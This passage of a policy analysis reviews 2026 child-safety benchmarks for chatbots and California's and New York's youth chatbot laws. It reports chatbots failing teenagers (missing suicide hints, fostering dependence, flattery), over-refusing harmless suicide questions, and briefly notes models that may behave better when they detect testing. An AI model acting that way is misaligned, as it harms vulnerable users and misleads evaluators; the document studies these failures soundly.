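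Existing safety filters did badly. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.73 for Aegis. YouthSafe, a filter that the researchers trained on part of their own data, scored 0.88, but it had an advantage because the others were trained on different data with different definitions of risk. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CAREBench* that the benchmark tests whether a filter detects a risk, not whether a chatbot replies well. Their own benchmark covers children who use AI and adults who use AI to harm children.

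*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the later studies. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The researchers copied a conversation at a chosen point and continued each copy differently, with the teenager accepting help in one and refusing it in another. A second language model graded the chatbots against 22 standards.

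The researchers ran the conversations with and without an added instruction that told the chatbot the user was 13 to 17 and summarised how to treat a teenager. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time without the instruction and 24.9% of the time with it. Failure rates without it ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instruction helped much more with some problems than with others, as the next table shows.

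| Standard the chatbot failed | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Not encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic and sexual limits | 26% | 5% |
| Not helping with drug misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

These rates are higher than a teenager would encounter in a single conversation, because a chatbot failed a standard if it broke that standard in any version of a situation. Without the instruction, failure rates were 19.9% in individual conversations where the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% in those where the teenager refused it. The tests also used the models directly, without the extra filters in apps such as ChatGPT.

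Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports a similar result from KORA, another 2026 benchmark. The average model failed almost half of KORA's scenarios, and its score rose by 26 points when the testers told it the user was a child of a certain age. Some of those failures are much milder than others, since KORA also counts doing a child's homework as a failure.

Both results show that telling a model a user's age can make a big difference, which supports having a separate version for teenagers. But a company could get much of the benefit without an age check by telling its chatbot to discourage dependence in every conversation, and few adults would lose much. Telling the model the user's age did not improve the two worst results in the table. A chatbot that misses a hint of suicide needs to get better at noticing such hints from users of any age.

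Detecting a risk is also not enough to ensure that a chatbot responds well. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply. When this reasoning mentioned a risk but did not include every step the situation required, 58% of the replies failed, compared with 66% when it missed the risk. When it included every step, 14% failed. Sometimes a model detected the danger but skipped a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

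Some dangers are missing from safety standards. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 17 sets of safety categories and found no category for a child who reveals that somebody is hurting her. They then sent five invented messages to six chatbots. In one, a child asking for help with homework mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry. In another, a child says that a friend is being abused and asks how to keep it secret. All six chatbots recognised the problem in the second example, but none of the 30 replies to the five messages asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The sample is very small, but the missing category helps to explain the result, since developers are unlikely to train for a case they do not measure.

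Nearly all of these "teenagers" are played by adults or language models. Clinicians found the simulated teenager in *SAFE-Teen* realistic, but no adolescents checked it. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), reviewers judged 70% of a simulated child's questions to be clearly childlike. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would with a real child.

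### Whether the training holds in new situations

No developer can train a model on everything a teenager might write, so its training has to generalise. A model that has learned to handle one kind of conversation must also handle other kinds.

In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed more often when the teenager used emotional pressure after the chatbot set a limit, even though the situation was otherwise the same. Failures rose by about 12 percentage points on both diagnosing mental illness and drug misuse. With the added instruction, they still rose by 9.9 points on diagnosis, but only 4.0 on drug misuse.

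*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models that help explain such results. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Teaching it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training and test situations were very different. Training on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents explaining Anthropic's principles also helped.

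These experiments did not involve distressed teenagers, so applying them to chatbots for minors is a guess. If the finding carries over, a company that collects its chatbot's worst replies about self-harm and trains on similar cases will raise the chatbot's test score but may not improve its behavior much otherwise. It might do better to teach the model why a frightened 14-year-old needs help from a person as well as a reply from a chatbot.

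Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that this kind of training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI has some more hopeful evidence. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted automated attackers better than earlier models had, even though the attackers differed from those in its training. But an attacker trying to extract dangerous information behaves very differently from a lonely teenager, who may never ask for anything forbidden.

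Models should be tested on cases their developers have not seen. Outsiders could write new cases each year and keep them secret until the test.

### The cost of too much caution

A chatbot can also fail by refusing too much. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which many chatbots would not answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?". In another study, only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based advice on prevention. A nurse, a novelist or a grieving father may have good reasons to discuss suicide, and a universal safeguard affects all of them. Turley made the statement about switching models in response to strong reactions from users.

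Refusals may do more harm to teenagers, because a girl who gets a refusal and a phone number may conclude that she should not have said anything. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* that benchmarks widely treat refusal as the main safeguard. The child-safety practitioners they interviewed showed that this is a mistake, because a reply can contain nothing forbidden and still leave a child worse off.

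Chatbots can sometimes become more cautious without becoming less helpful, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that rewrites an unsafe reply, or a bare refusal, as guidance suited to a teenager. Such a system could decline to give dangerous details and still ask the teenager what happened today.

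When a teenager does not want help, a chatbot that keeps suggesting she tell her mother may drive her away. But if it drops the subject, she may not talk to anyone else that night. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research, not involving chatbots, in which gently asking people what was keeping them from getting help made them more likely to use the help offered. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do this well.

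### Commercial pressure and unwilling companies

Companies may not want to make the changes that would help most. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to log off and see her friends, she spends less time using it, and Namvarpour and colleagues note that companies may profit from longer sessions and continued attachment. According to TIME (2025), the Raine family alleges in an amended complaint that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before Adam's death. One of the family's lawyers called this an "intentional decision" to put engagement first.

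Companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance, even though attached users are presumably good for business. But most of the evidence that this worked comes from OpenAI. Outside tests make it harder for a company to weaken its safeguards unnoticed, and Herlin found that several companies' newer models scored worse than their older ones.

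Some companies have barely started making their chatbots respond more safely. The Australian regulator eSafety found that the companion apps Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to help. Chub AI and Nomi had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Larger companies can be careless too. Common Sense Media found that Kids Mode did not work on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

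Better training at OpenAI or Google doesn't help a teenager who has moved to one of these apps, and it could make things worse for her if she left because of stricter limits on ChatGPT. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another problem because the original developer can't update the copies. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 such models, and every one gave unsafe replies to more than half of the questions about offline contact.

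An age gate therefore makes more sense for these products than for ChatGPT, because a minor loses less without a companion app that has no safety staff than without a general assistant she also uses for homework. But companies that neglect their chatbots' behaviour tend to neglect age checks too. eSafety found no robust age assurance at any of the companion services it examined.

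## California's and New York's laws: check ages or protect everyone

Companies that neglect both their chatbots' behaviour and their age checks are unlikely to improve either unless a law makes them. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states this year. Two of the most ambitious to pass, in California and New York, connect age checks to chatbot behaviour. A company can either identify which users are minors and protect them, or give everyone the protected version.

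### California's SB 1119

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law, also known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, builds on SB 243, a 2025 California law. SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol that prevents companion chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. That rule covers users of every age and stays in force.

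SB 243 also required companies to do three things for users they knew were minors: tell them they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. These rules gave companies an incentive not to find out anyone's age. SB 1119 replaces them with much longer rules and removes that incentive.

The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it. It covers chatbots that give humanlike replies, can meet someone's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In the law firm analysis *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general assistants. The exemptions include customer service bots, some video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that employers provide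 only to their staff.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. A company that determines ages can exclude minors, and then it only has to check ages and publish how it does so.

Companies that let minors use their chatbots have many more duties from 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess the risks to minors and take reasonable measures against the risks they find. If a company decides that a minor is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the minor a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not alert the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. The company can't sell minors' data or use personal information from their chats to target advertising at them,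 but it can show age-appropriate ads for products that a child shows interest in during a session.

By default, memory of past conversations and push notifications are off, a single session can last at most an hour, and daily use is limited to two hours. Only a parent can change these strict defaults. They stay in place if no parent has linked an account, so they are passive measures, unlike most parental controls.

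A company that treats everyone as a child must apply these limits to adults too, and can lift them only for people it actually knows are adults. This option therefore still involves age checks, but only for adults who want memory, notifications or more time.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages. Companies must have an independent audit by the start of 2029 and every two years after that, but those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption is probably the law's biggest weakness, because it is likely to cover most specialised companion apps, including apps like those eSafety found had no safety staff.

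The dates also seem to leave a gap. SB 243's rules for known minors end when SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements start six months later. Unless another law covers those months, California will briefly require less protection for minors than it does now.

### New York's S9051B

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not provide to any user unless it has used an accepted method to determine that the user is not a minor. The table summarises the list in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), next to the closest rule in California.

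| What New York prohibits for minors | Closest rule in California |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | No romantic interest; no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No requests for spending to keep the relationship going |
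| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | None |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Regular notices that it is an AI |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them | None |
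| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouragement of these |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | No discouraging a child from telling a professional or suitable adult |
| Putting engagement above safety | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

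California's list of 14 barred behaviours includes some that New York's lacks, such as trying to diagnose a child's illness and helping a child get round parental controls.

New York's law covers nearly any AI that holds an ongoing conversation, except narrow tools such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. This broad scope is consistent with JCOTS's view that there is no useful distinction between companion chatbots and general assistants.

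Until the attorney general's regulations on age checks take effect, companies must follow the standard in the law itself. A company may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one method of age assurance, including one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It may use the data only to check age, and must delete it immediately after the attempt. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warns that smaller companies may be tempted to make money from such data, and these limits should help with that problem. Companies will presumably keep the result of each check so they don't have to repeat it at every visit.

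The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The first draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would also have let injured people sue. If a user had hurt herself after a chatbot encouraged self-harm, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. The final law drops both provisions.

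Two of the twelve prohibitions could make chatbots worse at helping a teenager in danger. The ban on unprompted questions about emotions covers anything beyond a "direct response" to the user and has no exception for safety. If the 14-year-old writes only that she can't see the point of going to school any more, a good reply would ask what has happened and whether she is safe. A cautious company might decide that the ban covers those questions. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots already failed about half of the tests on indirect signs of suicide risk.

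The ban on using health information from earlier sessions has the same problem. It seems to forbid OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier conversations on minors' accounts. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general could perhaps solve both problems through regulations, but the law takes effect in less than a month.

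### The ban on flattery

The fourth prohibition, on flattery and sycophancy, shows how hard it is to define good behaviour in law. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. New York's first draft barred replies that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. The final law bars all flattery and sycophancy without defining either term. The table shows how the two versions and California's rule would apply to three invented replies to a 15-year-old.

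| Reply | New York's first draft | New York's law | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The opening line is strong, but the ending is rushed", about her short story | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| "You're a born writer", about a mediocre story | Allowed | Barred | Probably barred |
| "You have amazing discipline", after she says she has stopped eating lunch | Barred | Barred | Barred |

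The rules on disordered eating would probably cover the reply about lunch. The reply about being a born writer is harder to judge because it might be true. A regulator would have to assess her story first, and a company's filter would have to do the same millions of times a day.

A company would be safest if its chatbot praised as little as possible, but that would make the chatbot a discouraging tutor. Criticism is also risky in New York, because the law also bars replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. A chatbot might break that rule by saying "I think the ending is weak," but not by saying "The ending takes only two sentences."

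The first draft was easier to apply but probably too narrow. One compliment rarely endangers anyone, but a teenager who hears for months that she is brilliant may come to prefer the chatbot to friends who sometimes disagree with her. A rule that applies to each reply separately can't address this very well.

It would be better to regulate a chatbot's pattern of praise than its individual replies. Testers could give it a fixed set of good and bad essays and measure how often it praises the bad ones as if they were good. California's law leaves room for this approach because it requires "reasonable measures", not perfect replies. New York's law covers anything a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, so a single compliment could in principle be a violation. In LaCasse's article *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says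 it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

### When a company would check ages

What minors get under these laws depends partly on which option is cheaper for the company. As before, let p be the share of users who are minors and m the share of minors whom the age check misses. Let v be what the restricted features earn per adult, c the cost of a check per user, and k the share of adults who refuse or fail the check and so stay on the restricted version. Finally, let L be the expected legal cost of each missed minor. If we ignore what the company earns from minors, checking ages pays when

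(1 − p)(1 − k)v > c + p·m·L

The left side is the revenue the company keeps from adults who pass the check. The right side is the cost of the checks and of the mistakes.

Suppose a tenth of users are minors, and an age check costs 50 cents per user, misses 12% of minors and puts off 10% of adults. If the restricted features earn $20 a year per adult, as they might for an app that sells romantic role-play, the company keeps $16.20 per user by checking, or $15.70 after paying for the check. It would protect everyone only if each missed minor cost it more than about $1,300. If the features earn $1, as they might for a homework helper, the threshold falls to about $26. Companies are therefore most likely to protect everyone on products that earn little from the restricted features, and many of those products were probably less dangerous already.

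L may also be close to zero. New York's law counts a user as a minor only if the company actually knows the user is one, so a company that uses an accepted check and mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult has probably not broken the law. California's law seems likely to work similarly. This approach is fair to a company that did its best, but it gives companies little reason to use a better check than the minimum. Neither law limits the share of minors that a check may mistake for adults.

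Minors whom an age check misses get only the protections that cover everyone. In California, those include SB 243's suicide protocol. New York has required AI companion companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025, according to WSHU (2025).

California's default settings would be very hard to apply to every user of a general assistant. Few people who use ChatGPT at work would accept a limit of two hours a day, so OpenAI will almost certainly keep checking ages. Checking is also easy in apps, where the user's device will supply an age. Most large companies will therefore probably check ages, and the option to protect everyone may matter mainly to smaller products that people use briefly.

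Excluding minors could cost companies even less. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, and asked for one that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064*. SB 1119 doesn't ban minors, but it makes them expensive to serve. A companion app that earns little from teenagers could shut them out to avoid the risk assessments, audits and rules on behaviour, and some of those teenagers would move to apps that ignore the law.

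McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have also tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

### Laws that rely mainly on one layer

The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. An amendment limited the age checks to companion chatbots, according to Roll Call, so the bill depends on the distinction that JCOTS rejected. The bill also addresses how chatbots behave. Companies could face criminal penalties for knowingly offering a chatbot that draws minors into sexual conduct or pressures them to kill themselves.

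The bill then went to the full Senate (Covington, 2026), which does not appear to have voted on it. In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026), but it is unclear whether that would include the GUARD Act.

Australia's industry codes for AI companions, in force since March 2026, also rely largely on age checks to keep minors from sexual and self-harm material. According to Education Week, New York City and Los Angeles schools went further in September 2026, announcing bans on generative AI use by elementary and middle school students in New York and by all students in Los Angeles.

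California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, identifies minors but does not by itself make chatbots safer. The law, passed in 2025 and effective January 2027, requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during account setup and send apps the user's age group (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). SB 1119 adds rules for what chatbots must do with that information.

An app's developer must request the signal when someone downloads and opens the app. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the developer then legally has "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. This could help with chatbots that recognise a child and do nothing, since a company would no longer gain by claiming not to know the user's age range.

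But the signal is only as accurate as the age somebody entered during setup, and it fails if a child uses a parent's phone. When there is no signal, such as when the user opens the chatbot in a web browser, SB 1119 requires a stronger check. Eichen and Leong explain that draft state rules would accept face-based estimates, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declaration. California may therefore end up checking ages more strictly in browsers than in apps, though the chatbot is equally risky in both.

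### A voluntary flag, a duty of care and free speech

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supports crisis protocols but opposes much else in these laws. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises against age checks for all users, time limits and rules that "scapegoat" sycophancy. It proposes an optional "child flag" that parents could turn on once per device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and block that content for the child.

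This proposal requires nothing of adults and protects privacy well, but many parents probably wouldn't turn the flag on. Only about 47% of parents use screen-time controls on smartphones, and the children of the rest may need protection more. AB 1043 uses similar technology but makes the age question part of device setup, which should reach far more children and is only slightly more intrusive.

Others want a duty of care, which would make developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care of minors. *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by former federal officials Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, includes it among the options lawmakers could consider. Such a duty could cover dangers that nobody thought to list, such as a chatbot that responds badly when a child reveals abuse. ITIF objects that a vague duty would make companies so afraid of lawsuits that they would restrict helpful conversations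 about mental health, eating disorders and sexuality. The objection is serious because a chatbot that simply refuses to talk can also leave a teenager worse off.

Earlier drafts of SB 1119 included a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, according to CalMatters (2026), but the final law does not. It has a weaker requirement that companies reduce the risks their own assessments find. This is clearer than a general duty, but it could reward companies for doing less thorough assessments, which makes the exemption from audits more worrying.

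Congress is split on the same question. In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a children's online safety package that lacks the duty of care senators call essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own.

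Free-speech groups object mainly to the age checks. Nazzaro quotes critics who say the GUARD Act would burden the speech and association of any American who wants to use an AI chatbot. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* notes that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID, and quotes Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who considers all age verification an invasion of privacy.

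Supporters of age checks can cite the *Paxton* ruling, though it concerned only sexual material. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Transformer that the Supreme Court takes a narrower view of children's speech rights than of adults'. A better reply is that the California and New York laws let adults use a chatbot without proving their age if they accept the restricted version.

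That reply is weaker for New York, because the restricted version is not allowed to offer an opinion or a compliment even to an adult who has not proved their age. The judges who let Florida enforce its social media law reasoned that the law does not regulate what sites publish. New York's law directly regulates what chatbots say, so a challenge to its vaguer prohibitions could well succeed. If a court strikes down the ban on flattery, the rules on self-harm and sexual content should survive, because the law provides that its other parts remain in force.
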